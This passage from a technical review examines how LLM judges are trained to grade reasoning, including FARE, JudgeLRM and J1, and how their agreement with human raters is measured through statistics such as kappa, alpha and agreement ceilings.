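To build such a judge, developers give a language model an extra layer that outputs one number, without reasons. Huang and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a request to sort 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order, where one response is correct and the other is better presented but puts 9.11 first. Scores of 4.8 and 4.7 don't show whether the judge detected the error. A judge that writes a critique can state that 9.9 is larger than 9.11.

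### Rewarding the verdict

A generative judge writes a critique of both rationales and then a verdict. Preference datasets rarely include good critiques to imitate, so developers usually train the judge by reinforcement learning, using the same right-or-wrong reward for verdicts as for scores.

This reward does not depend on the critique's content. A judge that guesses is right on half the pairs, and training then reinforces all the text it wrote before each correct guess. The method can still work, because critiques that identify real errors should lead to the right verdict more often than critiques that don't.

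Writing a critique does not always make a judge more accurate. Huang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry judges and generative judges from the same two models on the same two preference datasets, then tested them on RewardBench, a collection of labelled pairs. The generative judge was more accurate overall in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 8.0 points. On the reasoning questions, it was ahead by 3 and 19 points when trained from Qwen2.5-7B, but behind by 10 and 14 when trained from Llama 3 8B.

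### FARE

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, applied this idea on a large scale. At Salesforce they trained two judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on 2.5 million examples, over a hundred times as many as J1's 22,000. The examples cover five tasks:

- choosing the better of two responses, which makes up a third of the data;
- finding the errors in a solution divided into steps;
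- deciding whether a response is correct, with a reference to compare it with;
- deciding the same thing without a reference;
- rating one response with a whole number from 1 to 5.

About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets, with labels from people or strong models. These had too few hard reasoning problems, so Xu and colleagues made the rest themselves in two ways. The first was error injection, in which they took correct function calls (the structured commands a model uses to operate software), inserted a fault such as an extra argument or the wrong type of input, and paired the damaged version with the original. The second was to sample up to 20 responses to a question with a known answer, using 12 different models. They could then pair any response whose final answer was right with one whose final answer was wrong.

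Most of FARE's training data had labels but no critiques, so the judge generated critiques during training. In each round, the current judge grades every example in a large batch four times, writing a critique and a verdict each time. The training loop keeps one attempt, chosen at random from those whose verdict matches the label, and drops the example if none match. It then fine-tunes the judge on the kept attempts and repeats the process on a new batch with the updated judge. For FARE-20B, the researchers also deleted the critique from 60% of the kept attempts, so that the judge could skip the critique when speed mattered.

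Like the matching of reconstructed reasons to ratings, this filter is loose, because a judge choosing at random would match the label at least once in four attempts on 94% of pairs.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) contains 350 pairs of responses to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models. In one pair, the task is to find the capacity of a noisy channel with a limit on its output power. One response treats the whole output as signal and gets 0.79 bits, while the other allows for the noise and gets the correct 0.5. Because some judges favour whichever response comes first, the judge sees each pair in both orders and must choose correctly overall. A judge that guessed separately for each order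 would score 25%.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, test the reasoning more directly. The benchmark has 3,400 model-written maths solutions, from grade-school to olympiad level, in which human experts marked the first wrong step or found no error. The judge has to do the same. Its score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with errors (a) and one on solutions without (b):

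F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that approves every solution has a = 0 and therefore an F1 of 0, however many solutions are correct.

| Judge | JudgeBench (%) | ProcessBench (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| FARE-8B | 55.7 | 63.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B, from which FARE-20B started | 59.4 | 73.9 |
| FARE-20B | 64.3 | 84.4 |
| J1-70B | 60.0 | not reported |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70.3 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9 | 84.6 |

FARE-20B matched GPT-5, a much more capable general model, at finding wrong steps, but scored 20 points lower at choosing the right response. Training had also improved its ability to find wrong steps more, by 10.5 points on ProcessBench, compared with 4.9 points for choosing responses. Much of the ProcessBench gain probably came from the step-level training examples, which were taken from maths datasets with a label for each step, so it is weak evidence that labels based on final answers teach a judge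 to find bad reasoning.

### When the right answer stands in for good reasoning

When developers build pairs from known answers, the labels record which answer was right, but developers then use the judge to decide which reasoning was good. Tan and colleagues make a sound argument for relying on answers, which is that untrained raters may prefer the longer or more plausible response to a hard question, while length and plausibility don't affect an answer key. But an answer key also accepts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, such as cancelling digits.

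Suppose a developer pairs the cancelling rationale with one that divides 16 and 64 by 16 but miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 5. The second rationale uses a valid method, but its answer, 1/5, is wrong, so the cancelling rationale is labelled as better. A judge trained on this pair learns to prefer a method that works only by accident.

How often such cases occur depends on how hard the problem is. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and their experts checked the steps in both. The solutions came from open models released by 2024.

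| Problems | Right-answer solutions that contained an error |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

The experts found the reverse, a wrong answer with no error in the steps, in fewer than 1% of solutions. A wrong answer is therefore good evidence of bad reasoning, but solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer through flawed steps. If developers built pairs from solutions like those in the last row, both rationales would contain an error in about half the pairs, and the one labeled better would be the one whose error happened not to affect the answer.

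Stronger models also reach right answers by bad reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) selected 32 questions on which a weaker model had sometimes found the right answer but never by valid reasoning. The reasoning contained errors in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27. These questions were chosen because they were likely to produce flawed reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

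Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) found flawed reasoning in 50 to 69% of the correct answers of three small models, using its own score with a cut-off of 0.8. The average on GSM8K was 55%, while Zheng and colleagues' experts found 3.5% on the same kind of problem. The studies used different models, but such a large gap suggests that the score counts many faults the experts would have accepted.

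ProcessBench scores are consistent with Lee and Hockenmaier's finding that training on utility labels does not teach judges to spot invalid steps well. Math-Shepherd, a step-level judge trained on utility labels, has an F1 of 31.5, while a judge of similar size that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels reached 56.5. The two started from different models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared judges trained with the same set-up and also found a very low F1 for the one trained on inferred step labels instead of annotations.

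### Reinforcement learning in JudgeLRM and J1

FARE's loop learns only from successful attempts. Reinforcement learning also makes unsuccessful attempts less likely and allows finer rewards than right or wrong. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the judge score both responses from 1 to 10 and gave it a reward with three parts. The judge gets 2 points if its scores put the responses in the right order and loses 1.5 if they don't. It gets 1 more point if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the total error is at most 2. It gets another 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as the gap between the labels. If the labels are 8 and 5, scores of 8 and 5 earn 3.2 points, scores of 7 and 5 earn 2.6, and scores of 5 and 8 lose 1.5.

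Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 100,000 pairs scored by GPT-4, then tested it on about 1,000 pairs with human labels. The judge agreed with people on 78.3% of pairs, compared with 73.6% for ordinary fine-tuning from the same model and 64.0% before training. Without the reward points for exact scores and wide gaps, agreement was 75.8%. The training labels avoid the problem of lucky answers, but they are GPT-4's opinions and include its mistakes. The pairs were also general responses to instructions, many of which need little reasoning to grade.

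J1's labels come from how the researchers built its 22,000 training pairs. In 5,000 of them, both responses are solutions to a maths problem, and the one with the right final answer is labelled better. The other 17,000 are pairs of responses to ordinary chat requests. A model altered each request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the worse response to the original. The chat labels therefore reflect whether a response addressed the request.

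Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues trained judges on each pair of responses in both orders. In one version, the judge received a reward only if it chose correctly both times. This raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that an 8-billion-parameter judge got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%. On PPE Correctness, a larger set of right and wrong responses, the share rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. The reward made the judge more consistent but no better at finding the right answer, as its accuracy in a single order on PPE Correctness fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

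The trained judges listed criteria, wrote their own reference answers and rechecked the responses, although the reward did not require any of this. Xu and colleagues kept FARE from writing reference answers, because a wrong one can mislead the judge and because solving a problem is often harder than checking a solution.

Final scores make it hard to tell which training method is better. FARE-20B beat J1-70B on JudgeBench, but J1-70B started from a weaker model and improved more, gaining 11.4 points compared with 4.9 for FARE-20B. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model without special training as a judge, scored higher than both, at 68.9%.

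### Using the reasons that raters write

Some raters do explain their choices, usually in a sentence or two, and a reward for the verdict ignores what they wrote. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use these explanations during training. They run one model in two roles. The student sees the question and the two responses, as it will in use. The teacher also sees the rater's explanation, z. At each token of the student's critique, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. The loss is the average over tokens of

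KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π(· | s_t, z) ),

where s_t is everything written so far, π gives the model's probabilities for the next token, and KL measures how far the first set of probabilities is from the second. The student gets guidance at every word, instead of one reward for the whole critique.

In one example, where the responses were stories, the student gave a probability of 0.83 to naming originality as a criterion. The rater's explanation had stressed details that a reader could verify, and the teacher, which saw that explanation, shifted probability towards words such as "correctness" and "fidelity". This was typical, as the words that name and define criteria made up 17% of the critiques but 44% of the total loss. Hong and colleagues got their best results by training only on the 30% of tokens where the explanation narrowed the teacher's choices least. They suggest that training on the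 other tokens encourages the student to memorise particular phrases.

With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat reinforcement learning on the verdict by 6.5 points on chat, 7.4 on factuality and 5.7 on staying on topic. On maths, it was level on one benchmark and 3.3 points behind on the other. This fits Hong and colleagues' explanation that in maths the judge mainly has to check carefully, because correctness is known to be what matters, while in chat it must first work out which qualities matter. Judging critiques of philosophical arguments, like those in LMCA, seems to require both, but none of these tests covers it. The method uses the rater's explanation only as a guide during training, and does not reward the judge for giving the same reasons as a person.

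### Moving between pairs and scores

Seeing two responses together can help a judge even when the aim is to score each one. For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings from 1 to 5 for 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. They had eight prompted models score the responses one at a time and side by side in pairs. Side-by-side scores matched the human ratings better for every model. Macro-F1, which averages performance over the five ratings, rose by 6 to 12 points, and accuracy at predicting which response people preferred, or whether they rated both the same, rose by 10 to 18 points. Adding three graded examples to the prompt for single responses helped less. The ratings concerned how natural, helpful and locally accurate the responses were, so the benefit could differ for rationales.

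J1's results seem to point the other way. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge on their pairs. It scored each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and earned a reward if the better response got the higher score. At 8 billion parameters, it was right on 57.7% of JudgeBench pairs, against 45.4% for the best pairwise version. But this measure requires a pairwise judge to be right in both orders, while order cannot affect a pointwise judge. MENLO showed each pair in one random order, so it did not penalise judges whose choice depended on the order. The pointwise judge's weakness is that it can give both responses the same score, as it did on 8% of the JudgeBench pairs. At 70 billion parameters, both kinds of judge scored 60.0%.

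Ties are a bigger problem when a judge checks a response against a list of yes-or-no criteria. With five equally weighted criteria, only six scores are possible. *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge is 90% sure that a criterion is met, the criterion counts for 0.8. If it is 60% sure, the criterion counts for 0.2.

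Rubric-ARROW alternates between training two models on preference pairs. One writes the criteria, and the other uses them to score responses one at a time. The scoring model scores each response in a pair several times and earns a reward for each score that falls on the correct side of the other response's average. If the better response averages 0.6, for example, a score of 0.5 for the worse one earns a reward but 0.7 does not. The model that writes the criteria earns a reward when they lead the scoring model to rank the pair correctly. Jiang, Dong and colleagues report a 3% improvement over strong earlier methods, on tests that mostly cover instruction following and chat.

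Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, start with labels on single responses (pointwise labels) and add pairs. They argue that responses to different questions differ in so many ways that a judge can't learn which difference decided the label. For each labelled response, a language model writes another response to the same question, changing as little as possible, that should get the opposite label. A second model checks the pair in both orders. The researchers then train the judge on the single responses and the pairs together, although in use it grades only single responses.

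They tested this on six yes-or-no criteria, including correctness and hallucination. The average macro-F1 was 90.4 with the added pairs and 87.9 without them. Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Learning to tell which of two responses met a criterion hardly helped the judge decide whether a single response met it.

Twins of this kind could also address the problem of lucky answers. A developer could pair the division rationale with the cancelling one, which reaches the same answer through an invalid step, so that only the reasoning could explain the label. Zangooei and colleagues did not test this, and a person or an automated check would still have to confirm that the altered step was invalid.

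Comparing two rationales directly can reveal small differences that a judge would miss when scoring them separately, but it does not show how good either rationale is. Ranking ten rationales by comparing every pair also takes 45 comparisons, or 90 in both orders, instead of ten scores. Training a pointwise judge on pairs avoids the extra comparisons, but it still does not establish what each score means in absolute terms. If J1's pointwise judge raised every score by one point, the order within each pair would stay the same, and so would the judge's reward. A developer who wants to reject bad rationales therefore still needs rationales that people have graded individually to determine which score should count as a pass.

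## How agreement with human raters is measured

Developers test a judge by having it grade rationales that people have rated and that were not in its training data. They then compare the two sets of grades using one of several statistics. A judge can do perfectly on one statistic and badly on another, so a claim that it "agrees with humans" means little unless the reader knows which statistic was used.

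### What each statistic measures

One hypothetical judge gives scores of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 to five rationales that a person rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Another grades 100 rationales as pass or fail and passes them all, although a person passed only 90.

| Statistic | What it measures | Judge that gives 3 to 5 | Judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the two grades are identical | 20% | 90% |
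| Cohen's kappa | How far identical grades exceed chance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far disagreement falls below chance | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Pearson's correlation | How closely the scores fit a rising straight line | 1 | undefined |
| Spearman's rank correlation | How similar the two orderings are | 1 | undefined |
| Mean squared error | How far apart the scores are, in squared points | 1.5 | 0.1 |

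Percent agreement is the simplest of these, but it can be high by chance when one grade is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the person each assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. If the judge passes every rationale and the person passes 90%, they agree on 90% of the rationales, even though the judge has identified none of the bad ones. Because p_e is also 0.9, κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

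Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between grades for the same rationale, and D_e is the average disagreement between grades picked at random from the whole pool. It works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement counts. For the judge that gives 3 to 5, the table uses the squared distance, so scoring a 4 as 4.5 costs much less than scoring a 1 as 3. In its basic form κ treats every mismatch alike, which is why it is so much lower for this judge.

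Pearson's correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every score or when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. This judge's score is always 2.5 plus half the person's score, so the correlation is 1, even though only one score matches and the judge scores a point too high on average. The mean squared error is 1.5, of which 1 comes from the high average and 0.5 from the judge's narrower range. Rank correlations such as Spearman's depend only on the order of the scores. Both Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are undefined for the judge that passes everything, because its grades never vary.

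The right statistic depends on how the scores will be used. A developer who wants to keep the best of several rationales only needs the judge to rank them correctly. But with a pass mark of 4, this judge would pass three of the five rationales, while the person would pass only two.

A judge model can rank critiques more accurately than another and still give scores that are further from the expert's. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested models on LMCA, their dataset of rated critiques, and measured both the ranking error and a weighted average of the distances between each model's scores and the expert's. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower ranking error than GPT-5 nano (0.118 against 0.152) but a higher weighted average distance (0.375 against 0.312).

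### High agreement with different scores

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested thirteen judges, two of them simple string-matching programs, on marking nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect. The task was much easier than grading rationales, because the answers were short and the judges had reference answers. Three people also marked a sample of the answers, and each agreed with the group's majority verdict about 98.5% of the time.

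Thakur and colleagues measured percent agreement and Scott's π, a statistic similar to κ that estimates chance agreement from the pooled grades of both raters. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers, but its π was 0.59. Some judges with over 90% agreement gave a model a total score more than 10 points away from the human score. The 90% must be an average over the nine models graded, because a judge that disagrees with people on less than 10% of one model's answers can't change that model's score by more than 10 points. Judges with a π above 0.8 gave scores within about 5 points of the human ones.

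The effect of a judge's errors on the total score depends on their direction. If a judge disagrees with human raters on 10% of answers and is too lenient every time, the total is 10 percentage points too high, but if it is too strict as often as it is too lenient, the errors cancel and the total is right.

Judges with consistent errors can still rank models well. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response had a π of 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, about as high as when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, so many of the differences between them were large. Ranking several rationales of similar quality would be a harder test.

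Results vary widely when the judge assesses longer text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and collected the levels of agreement with experts that some of them reported.

| Statistic | Studies | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 13 | 66% | 83% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | 13 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

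The rows cover different studies, so they don't show how the statistics compare for any one judge. Only 10 of the 134 studies used fine-tuning, so the figures mostly describe prompted judges. Agreement tended to be higher on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. It was 89% when a judge checked 13,290 statements from hospital summaries, and 73% when judges rated mental health counselling. Agreement could also fall sharply when the material changed. Claude Opus 4.6's κ fell from 0.78 to 0.24 after researchers altered the medical concepts it was checking.

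In one of these studies, a judge had 80% agreement but a κ of 0.59, which implies that about 51% agreement would be expected by chance. Li and colleagues warn that κ can be much lower than raw agreement when one grade dominates. But κ's correction is large even when two grades are used equally often, because raters would then agree half the time by chance.

Measured agreement depends as much on the human standard as on the statistic. Another judge in the review matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is far easier to meet because agreement with any one expert is enough.

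### The agreement ceiling

A correlation of 0.69 might be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how noisy the human ratings are. Careful people often give the same rationale different scores, and the average of a small panel still contains some of that noise. Here, a perfect judge is one that gives each rationale the average score it would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. Even this judge cannot predict the noise in the panel's average, so its correlation with the panel is below 1. The highest correlation it could reach is called the agreement ceiling.

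Suppose that differences in quality give a set of rationales a variance of 1, and that each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Half the variance in one person's scores then reflects quality, so the reliability of a single rater, R₁, is 0.5. This is also the correlation to expect between two raters. Averaging three raters cuts the noise variance to 1/3, which raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability for any number of raters, k:

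R_k = k·R₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·R₁).

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the ceiling on a judge's correlation with a human panel as the square root of the panel's reliability. Here the reliability is 0.75, so the ceiling is √0.75, or about 0.87. The square root is needed because 0.75 is the correlation between two noisy panels, while a perfect judge has no noise. With equally reliable raters, the ceiling would be 0.71 for one rater, 0.91 for five and 0.95 for ten.

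Ceilings for different groups of raters are comparable only if the panels are the same size. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the ceiling for ratings of coherence was 0.911 for five crowd workers and 0.890 for three experts. With three people in each panel, the experts had the higher ceiling, at 0.890 compared with 0.863 for the crowd workers.

If a judge's scores vary from run to run, the highest correlation to expect between the judge and the human panel is lower. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of image ratings, accounts for this by multiplying the panel's reliability by the judge's and taking the square root. If the panel's reliability is 0.75 and the judge's is 0.9, the limit is √(0.75 × 0.9), or about 0.82.

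Cumlin uses the ceiling to separate a model's faults from those of the ratings. A model that scored the quality of speech recordings had a correlation of 0.87 with human ratings over the whole dataset, where the ceiling was 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was lower too, at 0.70. The human ratings explain part of the drop, but the model was still far below the ceiling.

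Estimates of the ceiling can be very stable when each item has many ratings. *SCRIBE* (2026), which had at least eight ratings per item, calculated ceilings in two ways and got results within 0.005 of each other. But estimates can also depend heavily on the method. Cumlin split the raters of a set of films into two halves, whose average ratings had a correlation of 0.73. Cumlin's method predicted 0.72 from one half alone, while a common measure that assumes equal numbers of raters per item gave 0.90. These imply ceilings of 0.85 and 0.95. The estimates probably differed because some films had 5 ratings and others had hundreds.

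### LMCA's ceiling and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The LMCA score that Epoch AI charts is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the score's ceiling is roughly 85, based on how well experts agreed on a validation set of about 50 arguments. Four to six people rated each argument independently, and the raters then spent 7 to 8 hours in total discussing the set.

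If the square-root rule applies, a ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72. Most LMCA arguments have only one rating, as there are 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments. If 0.72 is the reliability of a single rater, three ratings per argument would raise the ceiling to about 0.94. The 0.85 ceiling is therefore largely due to how few people rated each argument.

The figure of 85 is uncertain, partly because 50 arguments is a small sample. If the reliability of 0.72 came from a single pair of raters, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.55 to 0.83, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.91. Using four to six raters narrows this range but does not remove the uncertainty.

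The estimate also depends on which arguments are in the validation set. Reliability depends on how large the real differences in quality are relative to the noise, so the same raters look less reliable when the arguments are all of similar quality. In the earlier example, reducing the variance in quality from 1 to 0.25 would lower the ceiling for three raters from 0.87 to 0.65. A validation set with more clear-cut cases than the full dataset would make the ceiling look too high.

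The calculation also assumes that raters' errors are independent, but LMCA's raters discuss large disagreements and sometimes revise their ratings, and several of them work together. If they share a mistaken view about an argument, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence about the argument's quality and lowers the score of a judge that doesn't share the mistake.

How closely raters agree also depends on which score is compared. Four LMCA raters assessed a critique of approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their ratings of the critique's strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall scores were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The ceiling of 85 applies only to the overall score.

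LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues maintain to compare models. A test of whether a model's stated beliefs are logically consistent and a set of decision theory questions make up 20% each. The limit is 85 for LMCA and 100 for the other two, so the highest possible index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 led on 10 August 2026 with 73.6, give or take 2.1.

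The right comparison for that number is 91, not 85. If Opus 5 had full marks on both other tests, an index of 73.6 would require an LMCA score of (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56, so its actual LMCA score is probably at least that. Cooper and colleagues report that even the best LMCA score was well below the ceiling. They loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, based on the roughly linear rise in scores since late 2024.

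### Comparing the judge with a left-out rater

The ceiling is the score a perfect judge would get. A developer deciding whether to stop hiring raters may care more about whether the judge is as good as another human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a way to check this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test requires at least three people who have rated the same items.

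The test leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person and the judge with everyone else. Suppose three people give a rationale 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it 4. Without the person who gave 3, the remaining scores are 4 and 5. The judge's root mean squared error from those scores is 0.71 and the left-out person's is 1.58, so the judge does better on this rationale. The researchers then calculate the share of all rationales on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.

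The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. A judge passes if it beats at least half the people after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because of the allowance, it can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace.

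Passing is also easier than reaching the agreement ceiling. If single-rater reliability is 0.5, a left-out person's scores would correlate at about 0.58 with the average of two others, while a perfect judge's would correlate at 0.82. A judge at 0.65 would agree with the group better than a typical person does but still be well below the ceiling.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts. Small changes to the prompt could change the result. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, GPT-4o mini beat none of the raters when the prompt contained only instructions. When the prompt also included four rated examples, it beat 77% of them on average.

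Results on SummEval also show a weakness in comparing judges by how often they match or beat a person. Mistral 7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's, but it did at least as well as the left-out person 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but did at least as well only 48% of the time. Neither model passed the full test when given instructions alone. Calderon and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to uneven scores. When most items get the same score, a judge can often match the group by always giving that score.

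Many datasets can't support this test because different people rated different items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) works on such datasets. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, the judge passes if the data show that disagreement, 1 − α, rises by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

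The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets, in 201 combinations. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 35% of the combinations passed, and 47% passed with the best prompt for each. No model passed on a dataset about persuasion, which may be the closest of the 20 to grading arguments. The human panel's alpha on that dataset was 0.31, and it fell to 0.18 or lower when a model's ratings replaced one in three of the human ratings.

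One set of images had known right answers, so the test's verdicts could be checked. The test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

A pass means little when human raters barely agree with each other. The permitted loss grows with human disagreement, so in simulations a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that.

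### How many rationales people need to rate

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items for their test, although a good judge typically needed 100 to 150 to pass with the smallest allowance. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 were often enough. In their simulations, a judge that was better than the human raters passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. By these standards, LMCA's validation set of about 50 arguments is barely large enough, and most of the other arguments have too few ratings to use.

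Measuring a judge's correlation with human raters precisely takes many rationales. If the measured correlation is 0.70, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.82 with 50 rationales, 0.58 to 0.79 with 100, and 0.65 to 0.75 with 400. After checking 100 rationales, a developer who requires a correlation of at least 0.6 could not be confident that this judge qualifies.

Rating 300 rationales once takes about as much work as rating 100 of them three times. The larger set covers more kinds of reasoning, but estimating the ceiling requires repeated ratings. LMCA has one rating for most arguments and several for a small subset. Cumlin recommends estimating the ceiling from at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

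Developers usually choose at random which rationales people will rate, but a small random sample can be unrepresentative. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other models to reduce that risk. The judge and several other models score every item, which is cheap, and the researchers calculate how well the judge agrees with the other models overall. They then draw 20 random subsets of the size they can afford to have rated and keep the one in which this agreement is closest to the overall figure. People rate only that subset.

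Across 15 sets of human ratings, this selection method reduced the average error in estimating a judge's agreement with people by 18.7%. It needed about a third fewer human ratings to match the accuracy of random selection. On a medical dataset, 25 ratings were as accurate as 50 chosen at random. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour for a specialist, using 25 fewer ratings saves $1,041.67.

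When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors over 40 trials, their method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons. In individual trials it did so only 54% of the time, and with 50 ratings the two were about even. A developer using the method once should therefore expect a smaller advantage than the averaged results show.

The method also assumes that if a subset misrepresents the judge's agreement with other models, it will misrepresent the judge's agreement with people in a similar way. On some datasets the method did worse than random selection, which Unell and colleagues attribute to failures of this assumption. The assumption could fail when models share a weakness. For example, if they all overrate fluent but mistaken critiques, they will agree with each other on items where people would disagree with them, and their scores won't show that the subset contains too few of those items.

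## What agreement with human raters does not show

A judge model can agree with human raters as closely as the noise in their ratings allows and still grade reasoning poorly. The raters may be unsuited to the task, or may reward something other than sound reasoning. The model may also reach the right verdicts for bad reasons, or agree with people only on the kind of text used in the test.

### Whose ratings they are

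Three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 news summaries in SummEval from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Diya Narayanan compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with both groups. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'.

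The crowdworkers agreed with each other, so carelessness is unlikely to explain this. One crowdworker's ratings typically had a correlation of 0.62 with the average of the other four. Both groups' average ratings were reliable enough to allow agreement of up to about 0.9 on coherence.

A weak judge does not explain the low agreement with the crowd either. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's rating no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. Narayanan also tested six sizes of the same model, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but agreement with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05.

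No judge could satisfy both groups. If a judge's correlation with the experts is a, and the experts' correlation with the crowd is b, then the judge's correlation with the crowd cannot exceed

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Here b is about 0.04, so a judge that reached 0.9 with the experts could reach at most 0.47 with the crowd.

Sixteen programs wrote the summaries. Which program wrote a summary explained 18 to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on which article the summary was about. Narayanan ruled out summary length as the cause but could not identify the real one. Another difference is that the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once.

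Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, found a similar effect in SummEval with other judge models. They combined the scores of seven judge models into one estimate of each summary's quality and did the same with the human ratings. The rank correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 when the human estimate included all eight raters and 0.69 when it included only the experts.

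The correlations show only that the experts and the crowd are not interchangeable. The experts may be the right standard, and SummEval did set the crowd's ratings aside, but reliability can't decide between the two groups because both are reliable. The evidence also comes from a single dataset of summaries, not rationales, because few datasets keep ratings of the same items from two groups.

Experts are harder to identify for arguments in philosophy or politics. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so a judge's agreement with that dataset is mostly agreement with one person. Ratings from a second, independently recruited group would show how much of that agreement extends to other raters.

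### The right verdict for the wrong reasons

A pairwise verdict usually has only two possible values, so a judge can often get it right without noticing what mattered. In one example, a user asked for ads of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips, using the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. A human expert preferred response B, noting that response A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the character limit, while response B left out the idea of playing in advance.

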